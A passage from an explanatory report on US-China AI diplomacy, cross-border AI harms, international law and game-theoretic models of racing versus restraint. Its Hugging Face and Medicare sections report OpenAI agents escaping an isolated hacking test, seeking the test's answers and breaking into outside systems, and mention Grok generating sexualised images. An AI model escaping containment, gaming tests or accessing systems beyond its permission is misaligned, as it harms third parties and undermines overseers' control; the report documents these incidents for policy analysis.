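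These definitions would produce different warnings. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese firm's servers during a test and leaves without damaging anything. Triolo's trigger would cover this, but a threshold of serious harm would not. Without a warning, China might discover the intrusion itself and have to guess whether it was an attack. A warning would be most useful in this situation, because the American government could explain what had happened before anyone retaliated.

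The texts also leave open who would answer. Triolo expects the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutes. Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A government also cannot pass on what it does not know, and Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

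The published texts also don't require either country to use the channel. The 1986 nuclear accident convention requires states to notify others of certain accidents, but in September the United States and China agreed only that a line of communication should exist. Either government could therefore stay silent about an embarrassing failure without breaking a written promise.

Chinese officials, like American ones, have described the September results more ambitiously than the published lists do. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Preventing misuse together would mean acting against particular people or products, or at least agreeing on safeguards, but the dialogue in the published lists is only for exchanging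 views.

The Chinese text also says the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military accident, although the published promise does not mention AI. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But the memorandum was still unfinished in early December, and progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The memorandum can build on the two armed forces' regular meetings on unsafe encounters. An AI channel has no comparable history, so it could easily take longer.

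### Shenzhen: the written record and the spoken one

In the weeks before the presidents met again, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also expected them to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious, saying on 10 November that each side had heard the other's perspective in technical-level conversations, "but we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS.

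Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's written account of the meeting, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". He had used almost the same words about human control in Washington two months earlier. The account attributes the statement to Xi alone and does not mention guardrails, military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

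Whether the governments held the exchange they had promised for November depends on what they meant by "exchange". The Korea Times wrote in September that the White House was probably referring to the presidents' meeting. If so, a conversation between Trump and Xi about AI was enough to keep the promise. But it would not replace the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had described, which requires engineers and documents.

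The American claims about Shenzhen come from statements by Trump and Bessent. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said both had shown strong interest in superintelligence but had not discussed a specific definition. The next day, at the White House, he said AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us".

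This was a considerable change for a president who had said in September that he wanted to leave AI as it was. But he described the guardrails as something still to come. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found no details of what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply in two such different countries. A guardrail could be a ban on certain uses or a list of recommended tests. Trump also still opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. He might not consider an agreement between two presidents globalist, but his opposition leaves little room for extending the guardrails to other countries.

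Bessent made the more specific claim, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He added that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

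The leaders could have put an agreement on military AI in writing, but there is no such text. When they met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, on the same trip, the three issued a joint statement whose subjects, according to the Korea Times, included UN reform, nuclear risks, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts. Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately, since Xi may well have agreed with a general remark by Trump, or Trump with one by Xi. But when only one side has described an agreement, the other side's generals have no instructions to take from it, and China could later say without contradiction that it had promised nothing so specific.

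Bessent's two sentences also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of target in the last seconds before it strikes, which AI already makes in some weapons, but "major military operations" probably would not. Centrum.cz asks whether it would be enough for a human to approve an operation as a whole, or whether a commander would have to confirm every strike. For example, an officer might approve a plan in the morning that lets a swarm of drones choose and attack vehicles all day, without confirming any of the strikes. According to TechRadar, neither government has explained which reading it prefers or how anyone would monitor compliance.

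Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries can. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. A human would still sign the order, so both governments could claim to be keeping the agreement. Liao also acknowledges that researchers have produced few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war, which makes it harder for negotiators to know where the limits should be.

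### How far the agreements reach

The next table shows which of the six levels of cooperation each item would reach if the governments carried it out, and what they have done so far.

| Date | Item | Level if carried out | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | AI talks, with one round in Geneva | Shared facts, if the sides pooled evidence | Shared words |
| November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Mutual limits | A stated limit without checks |
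| May 2026 | Agreement to launch a dialogue | Shared facts, if the sides pooled evidence | Shared words; the September text took it over |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits | Shared facts, if the sides pool evidence | Shared words; talks have begun |
| September 2026 | Incident channel | Incident notification | Agreed in principle, with key terms unspecified |
| September 2026 | Joint prevention of misuse | Common standards or mutual limits | Shared words, in Wang's account |
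| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Common standards or mutual limits | Trump's announcement, without details |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | Mutual limits | Shared words, in Bessent's account |

The most ambitious items have the least backing, partly because a limit can be easy to announce if nobody defines it. The incident channel is more modest, but both governments have confirmed it in writing, and it would fill the gap in emergency procedures that the summits and the UN have left open. It is also new, whereas the agreements to talk partly repeat one another: the two countries agreed to a dialogue under Biden, agreed in May 2026 to launch one, and established one in September.

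Some analysts see value in these small steps. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Others who spoke to CBS News for *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. On this view, a dialogue can be useful without producing a limit, because an official who has spent a year discussing AI accidents with a foreign counterpart can better judge whether a sudden intrusion is an accident.

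Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the US National Security Council, is less hopeful about what can follow. He told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He argued that cooperation is harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue could build confidence. In The Straits Times, Chan likewise calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he believes Trump is more willing to approve talks because he is confident in the American lead.

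Chinese experts have been similarly modest about what the two countries can do together. A scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She recommended narrow work on shared risks, including technical exchanges on safety testing and ways to communicate about incidents, and warned that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

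The analysts largely agree about the next few months but disagree about what might come later. The record so far fits McGuire's view better. In three years, the two governments have not published a joint assessment of AI's risks or a definition of an incident, and the talks that began in Geneva lapsed for two years. But they agreed in principle on an incident channel within days of Bessent's proposal, while still competing hard over the technology. That suggests rivalry may be less of an obstacle to notification than to limits. The evidence would be much stronger if either government had used the channel to tell the other about a failure of its own.

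Relations became more strained after Shenzhen. On 30 November, American agencies warned companies about growing risks in China, and Beijing objected to the warning and to tighter American controls on access to advanced chips, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The next day Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was seeking "strategic stability" with China and was open to bargaining, The Korea Times reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

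## What did states do when AI systems caused harm across a border?

AI systems from American companies had already caused harm abroad when the United States and China agreed in principle on an AI incident channel in September 2026. Users of one chatbot had made sexualised images of real people around the world. AI agents being tested had broken into an Australian government portal and the systems of Hugging Face, a technology company. The affected governments mostly acted alone, under their own laws. Published accounts of the two break-ins contain no record of one government warning another, although governments may have done so privately.

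### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for editing pictures, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. The surge started on 31 December, and X did not restrict the feature until 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The site cites an estimate that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child abuse images at 23,000 or more.

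Many governments reacted within days or weeks. The table shows some of their responses, most of which appear in Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

| Government | Response | Legal basis | Where its reach ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok | National powers over online services | Users in their own countries |
| Britain | The regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation | Online Safety Act | Services available in Britain |
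| France | Prosecutors widened an inquiry into X and raided its Paris offices | French criminal law | Evidence and executives in the United States |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep documents, then opened an investigation | Digital Services Act | Services in the EU, though fines depend on worldwide revenue |
| California | The attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | State law | One American state |

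India also demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the sexualised deepfakes or face legal action. xAI responded by blocking them in places where they were illegal. But a user in a country without such a law could still make one of a woman in Jakarta, and Indonesia could do nothing about it.

The European Union had some of the strongest legal tools. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its yearly global revenue. The Commission opened its Grok investigation on 26 January, after weeks of hesitation, because it considered X's fixes insufficient, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026). One question was whether X should have sent the Commission a risk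 report before launching Grok's new functions, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months later, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. She asks whether Europe needed the ban or needed to enforce its existing law.

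The Commission had fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, before the surge in images, for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restrictions on researchers. The American government treated even that fine as an attack on an American company, and in September 2026 it asked to join X's legal challenge at the EU's General Court. The US Department of Justice accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction" (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission replied that making laws to protect its citizens was the EU's "sovereign right" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). The outcome could affect any later fine over Grok, because the parties disagree about which companies and whose revenue the Commission can take into account.

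France met more direct resistance. Paris prosecutors had extended an existing inquiry into X to cover the Grok images, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*, and they wanted to question Musk. In April the US Justice Department refused by letter to help, calling the case "politically charged" and contrary to American free speech protections, according to Reuters' *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*. Reuters was relaying a Wall Street Journal report that it could not verify. The quoted parts of the letter do not mention the images, so the department may have objected mainly to the rest of the inquiry, which included X's algorithms and use of data.

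### The Australian health portal

On 18 June 2026 in the United States, early morning on 19 June in Australia, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI was testing the agent by having it research public spending on medicines. The company later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

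The Australian prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach 92 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to tell Australia, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later.

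OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. On 15 September staff confirmed the weakness, told the country's cyber intelligence agency and took the portal offline. They rated the incident's impact as "low". Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September, after a ministerial adviser asked by text message whether anyone had involved the institute.

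In Information Age's account of those nine days, Australian officials sought information directly from OpenAI, and the network of AI safety institutes, to which Australia and the United States both belong, played no part. The officials also worried that OpenAI would disclose the breach before they did. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company to agree not to publish anything without Australia's consent. A government that suffers a breach can therefore have its own reasons to keep quiet, at least for a while.

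Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. He set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents and whether anyone had broken Australian law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

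OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that sharing partial information was better. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI supported mandatory reporting, which the Australian government was considering.

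### Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, happened after the Medicare breach but became public first. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had hired forensic specialists and told law enforcement agencies, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. The models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and searched for the test's answers.

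Private organisations did much of the technical investigation. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check what the models had done, and the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. The public authorities known to have been involved were American. Someone had alerted the FBI well before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, according to Reuters' *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI après le piratage de Hugging Face*. In August, several American states demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it could run them safely, and Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer protection law.

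This case is the weakest of the three as a test of international cooperation because Hugging Face is an American company, although it has French founders and users worldwide. No government is publicly known to have notified another. The OECD's incident monitor carried an entry on 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but it was an automated summary of a case OpenAI had already made public.

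The Hugging Face attack mattered abroad mainly because it led OpenAI to review its earlier tests, and that review uncovered the Medicare breach. Australia therefore learned about an intrusion into its own systems partly because a company in another country had caught and announced a different one.

American law might not have required OpenAI to report either break-in. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws from California, New York and Illinois that list four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to escape control, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The paper concludes that the Hugging Face attack arguably did not fully fit any category. The Medicare breach, which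 injured nobody, probably would not have fit either.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. But ten days later he said that people should be able to sue AI companies over such intrusions, according to Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026).

### What international law already requires

States already have a general duty, often called the no-harm rule, to prevent significant harm to other states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a private smelter had done to land in the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice said more broadly that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights.

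The duty requires due diligence, so a state must make a reasonable effort but need not guarantee success. How much effort is reasonable depends on how serious and foreseeable the harm is and on what the state can do. A government that supervises its laboratories carefully might therefore comply even if an agent escapes, while one that ignores repeated escapes would find it much harder to show that it had complied.

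The Court applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It called the standard of due diligence "stringent" and said that states must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate. It also said that a state can break the law by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers, but the opinion is not binding and concerns the environment. France and the Netherlands have said that due diligence is a binding duty for computer systems, but Britain and Israel have doubted it.

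In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drafted articles that would require a state to warn others of an emergency without delay. States have never turned the articles into a treaty. The articles also cover only harm with physical consequences, so they might apply to a pathogen designed with AI but would not apply to stolen statistics or a faked photograph.

It is also hard to hold a state responsible for what a private company does. Under a separate set of the Commission's articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's own mainly when the company exercises governmental powers, when it acts on the state's instructions or under its control, or when the state later adopts the conduct. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the Court required "effective control" of the particular operation and found that American funding and training of rebels there was not enough.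 Nobody has suggested that American officials directed OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI says it did not intend the agents' actions.

Australia would therefore have to argue that the United States had failed to supervise OpenAI. It would struggle to show that the harm was significant, since its own deputy prime minister had called it minor. It would also have to show that American officials should have foreseen the breach, which happened a month before the Hugging Face attack made the danger widely known. The argument would be stronger for a similar breach today. Even then, the United States would have to consent to a case before the Court, because in the 1980s it withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

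The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, offers more practical help. Each party must keep a contact point available at all hours to help the others preserve data, collect evidence and find suspects. The United States, Australia, France and Britain are all parties, so the governments most involved in these cases already had a way to work together.

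But it is a channel for criminal investigations, and the convention's offence of illegal access requires intent, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent breaks in during a test without being told to. A party may share its investigators' findings without a request, but it does not have to. States can also refuse assistance on several grounds. When no other treaty governs the request, these include that it concerns a political offence or threatens their essential interests. China and Russia have not joined the convention.

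### Missing channels or missing will?

Just Security calls the response to Grok "a clear failure of infrastructure rather than political will". It argues that this should have been an easy case, since governments responded within days and child abuse images are illegal everywhere, but that governments lacked a way to act together quickly. It proposes a standing network of AI safety institutes that would share incident data within 24 to 48 hours.

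Faster warnings would have made little difference to the Grok case, because the images were public and regulators everywhere knew about them. The regulators needed help from the United States, the government with the most power over X and xAI. France asked it for legal assistance and, if the reported letter is genuine, the United States refused. The European Union had a law, investigators and the power to impose large fines, but after more than ten months it had not reached a decision. Legal complexity may explain some of that delay, but the United States was also putting pressure on the Commission. Just Security also suggests a minimum duty to respond to another country's warning. This would have helped more than faster warnings, but the United States would have to accept the duty first.

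The Medicare case fits the infrastructure explanation much better. Australia and the United States are close allies, and there is no sign that Washington wanted to hide the breach. But a 48-hour deadline for governments would have saved little time by itself, because OpenAI took about 83 of the 92 days to find and report the breach. The deadline would have helped only if combined with company reporting laws like those Triolo thinks the US-China channel would need.

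Governments neglected mandatory reporting laws rather than opposing them. Their choice not to pass such laws can fairly be blamed on a lack of will, since the Seoul leaders had raised incident monitoring in 2024. But before the summer of 2026, governments had no well-known example of an escaped agent to make reporting seem urgent. Australia began considering mandatory reporting within weeks of learning about the Medicare breach, and OpenAI said it would welcome the rules. There was open opposition over Grok, where European governments had already asked for what they wanted and the United States had opposed their efforts to regulate X.

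## Why can states that fear the same outcome still fail to restrain themselves?

Cooperation can also fail when no government is careless or hostile. Two governments may fear the same catastrophe and each still add to the danger, because holding back alone would mean giving up a lot without making either of them safe. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this happens and what would change it.

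### Two states and one danger

Suppose two states are developing a dangerous technology. Each must either restrain itself or race, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a state, all things considered. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gains a lead and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 1.

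We can now add a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 20, whoever caused it. It cannot happen if both states restrain themselves. It has probability p if one state races and a slightly higher probability, q, if both do. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by 20, so a 2 per cent chance takes 0.4 from each state's payoff. The table shows one state's payoff in each situation.

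| State's choice | Rival's choice | No catastrophe | Small danger (p = 0.02, q = 0.024) | Large danger (p = 0.10, q = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Restrain | 4 | 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 | 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 |

Without the catastrophe, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. A state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

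Even with the small danger, each state still does better by racing than by restraining itself, whether its rival holds back (3.6 to 3) or races (0.52 to −0.4). Both states therefore run a 2.4 per cent risk of a catastrophe that both want to avoid, though neither has made a mistake. A government in this position could sincerely sign a declaration warning of catastrophic harm and still go on racing.

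The large danger turns the situation into a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each state now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), but still does better by racing if its rival races (−1.4 rather than −2). The situation is therefore stable if both states hold back or if both race, because neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call these outcomes Nash equilibria. Each state would much prefer the one in which both hold back.

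What a state should do now depends on how far it trusts its rival. Let r be the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Its expected payoffs are:

- from restraint, 3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2
- from racing, 2r − 1.4(1 − r) = 3.4r − 1.4

Restraint and racing have equal expected payoffs when 1.6r = 0.6, where r is the probability that the rival holds back, so restraint is the better choice only if r is above 0.375. A state that thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back should race, even though it most wants mutual restraint.

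States need less trust in each other when the danger is greater. If q is always a fifth larger than p, as in both examples, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does until p reaches 5 per cent. At 6 per cent, a state needs to be about 79 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before restraint makes sense, and at 10 per cent it needs to be 37.5 per cent sure. Above 25 per cent, restraint is best even against a rival that races. Shared fear therefore has to be strong enough to make restraint worthwhile, and when p is between 5 and 25 per cent, each side must also trust the other.

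Governments must also agree on how large the danger is, and signing the same text doesn't show that they do. Suppose one government thinks the danger is large and the other thinks it is small. The second will race whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will race too, because holding back while its rival races is the worst result it can get. A joint declaration that names a danger without saying how likely it is could hide this disagreement.

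### Which game are states playing?

Researchers who apply these games to AI disagree about the payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", because the race is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if the other did. On this view, survival matters more to states than any promise they could realistically make to each other, so promises are useful mainly for giving each state confidence that the other will hold back.

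*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. It models a race in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe would harm all the players equally. This shared harm cancels out when a player compares deploying its system now with waiting, so the players may race even though they expect to end up worse off. The paper calls the conditions under which this happens a "suicide region", which gets larger as the catastrophe gets worse.

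The table shows how such a cost can have no effect on a state's choice. Under the large danger, a state whose rival is racing already faces an expected loss of 2, whether or not it races itself. It therefore weighs only the extra danger from its own racing, which costs it 0.4, against the gain of 1 from keeping up. If its racing added no danger, it would race however terrible the catastrophe was. The two papers therefore differ largely over whether one state's restraint could help prevent the disaster. It could if the other state were willing to stop too, but not if somebody was going to build the system anyway.

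They also leave open how much states care about beating each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma because each side values its own capability minus its opponent's, multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". This is a concern with relative gains, and even a little of it can make mutual restraint unstable in a stag hunt. Suppose each state subtracts a fraction w of its rival's payoff from its own. Under the large danger, mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3w and racing alone is worth 2 + 2w, so once w passes one fifth, each state prefers to race against a restrained rival. If w were 1, the catastrophe would not affect the choice, because it hurts both sides equally. Few governments are likely to be that indifferent to their own ruin, but a weight of one fifth is easy to imagine between military rivals.

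Nobody has measured these payoffs, and governments have good reasons not to reveal them. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, complained that most of the work in theories built on two-by-two games is arguing about what the right preferences are. The AI papers have the same problem, since their assumptions about danger and rivalry largely determine whether they find a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The games can show the conditions under which restraint would make sense, but not whether any particular pair of states meets them.

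### How much caution to give up

A government or company often decides how much caution to give up for speed, but seldom has to choose between racing and stopping altogether. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this trade-off between caution and speed for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, so at a level of 0.7 the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the other teams get 1 minus their "enmity" towards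 it. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model gives an equilibrium for each of three cases: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. Greater enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. The race is safer when capability matters a lot relative to risk-taking, because teams then gain little by skimping on safety.

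The paper's more surprising result is that knowing more about capability can raise the chance of disaster. Its formulas can be applied to two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capability varies over a range twice as wide as the safety scale. The chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is one in three if each knows only its own, and about 42 per cent if each knows both. With five equally hostile teams, it is 60 per cent even if none of them knows any team's capability.

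Information is harmful in the model because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Public knowledge of everyone's capability is generally more dangerous than each team knowing only its own, but it can be safer when enmity is low and risk-taking matters a lot. Even then, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

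The result concerns information about who is ahead, so it isn't an argument against shared facts or inspections. An inspector would check whether a laboratory keeps its safety promises, which the model doesn't include. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, joint projects and agreements could reduce enmity or move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. Still, the result gives a reason for caution about public rankings of AI capability, particularly between hostile rivals that are nearly level. That reason is weaker if the race has no single finish, because several developers may then build comparable systems and a developer would lose much less by coming second.

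### Repeated dealings and hard bargaining

These models treat the contest as a single race, but governments deal with each other for decades and can punish cheating. In Fearon's example, two rivals might leave each other's spy satellites alone because either could retaliate for an attack by shooting down the other's.

States can sustain restraint even in the small-danger prisoner's dilemma if they face it repeatedly. Suppose two states make the same choice every year, and each restrains itself until it catches the other racing, after which both race permanently. A state that cheats gains 0.6 a year until its rival notices (3.6 instead of 3), then loses 2.48 a year (0.52 instead of 3). If the rival notices after one year, a state doesn't gain by cheating as long as it values each year's benefits at least about 20 per cent as much as the previous year's. If detection takes five years, that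 threshold rises to 72 per cent. Most governments are probably more patient than that, so with these payoffs an agreement could survive fairly slow detection.

But the calculation holds only if the cheated state can still punish the cheater. In a race for a decisive lead, the winner might be too strong to punish, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no normal relations to return to. Repeated dealings therefore help most when AI brings gradual advantages, and least in the all-or-nothing race that *Strategic Preemption* describes.

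Fearon accepts that agreements are easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, but argues that this also makes agreements harder to reach. States can nearly always choose among several deals, which they rank differently, so they must bargain over the terms before they can enforce anything. For example, a freeze on AI at today's levels would suit whichever state was ahead, while an equal ceiling set somewhat higher would let the other catch up. Both states might prefer either deal to no deal and still fail to agree on one.

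In his model, two states hold out for different deals until one gives in, and they then enforce the deal through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When states care more about the future, a better deal is worth more to them, and they lose relatively little by waiting another year for it. If they discount the future half as heavily, the expected delay doubles. Two governments that expect AI to matter for generations would therefore have a strong reason to hold out for better terms. Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the state that got the worse terms is more tempted to break the deal.

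Fearon's model also suggests a way to tell serious negotiations from empty ones. If states think they could not enforce any deal, they have no reason to bargain hard and can agree to terms they never intend to honour. Long arguments over definitions and ceilings can therefore be a sign that negotiations are serious. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced after Shenzhen had no published terms. That fits a promise that neither side thinks it could enforce, but it also fits talks that have barely begun or are still private.

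Fearon notes that leaders must also win over their own ministries and interest groups, which makes every new offer difficult to make. Disagreement among American officials has slowed the military crisis memorandum with China in much the same way. AI adds a further complication because private companies do most of the racing to develop it. A government might sincerely want restraint but lack the laws or the votes to impose it on them.

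### Free-riding and uncertain thresholds

When many states share a danger, each has a smaller effect on the outcome and a greater temptation to free-ride, which means benefiting from the restraint of others without restraining itself. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments in which players in groups of ten could buy chips that represented cuts in emissions. A cheap chip cost 10 cents and paid 5 cents to every member of the group, including the buyer. Each purchase therefore made the group 40 cents better off and the buyer 5 cents worse off, so a selfish player would buy none.

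Free-riding on AI limits would look a little different, because few states can build frontier models. If those few stopped, most other governments could not simply take their place, though some might host companies that wanted to escape the rules. An agreement among a small group of states could therefore be a sensible place to start. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) describes growing interest in such small groups for climate policy, and reports that many people saw a joint US-China announcement on emissions as a way to encourage less motivated countries.

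A known point of no return can remove the temptation to free-ride. If every state knows that disaster follows once total effort falls below a certain level, each can see that its own shortfall would cause it. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies this to large emitters such as China and the United States. Each has a selfish reason to cut emissions if it is confident that enough others will, because its own cuts could then prevent the catastrophe. In such cases, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the threat of natural catastrophe itself enforces an agreement.

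Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 and could buy ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1. The students first proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of their own contributions. They then made a single round of real contributions. If the group fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum, taken partly from a separate €20 reserve if necessary.

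In half of the groups, the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Eighteen of these 20 groups avoided the catastrophe. In the two that failed, one member had contributed far less than pledged. It made little difference whether the loss was a known €15 or an unknown sum between €10 and €20.

The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and all of them suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

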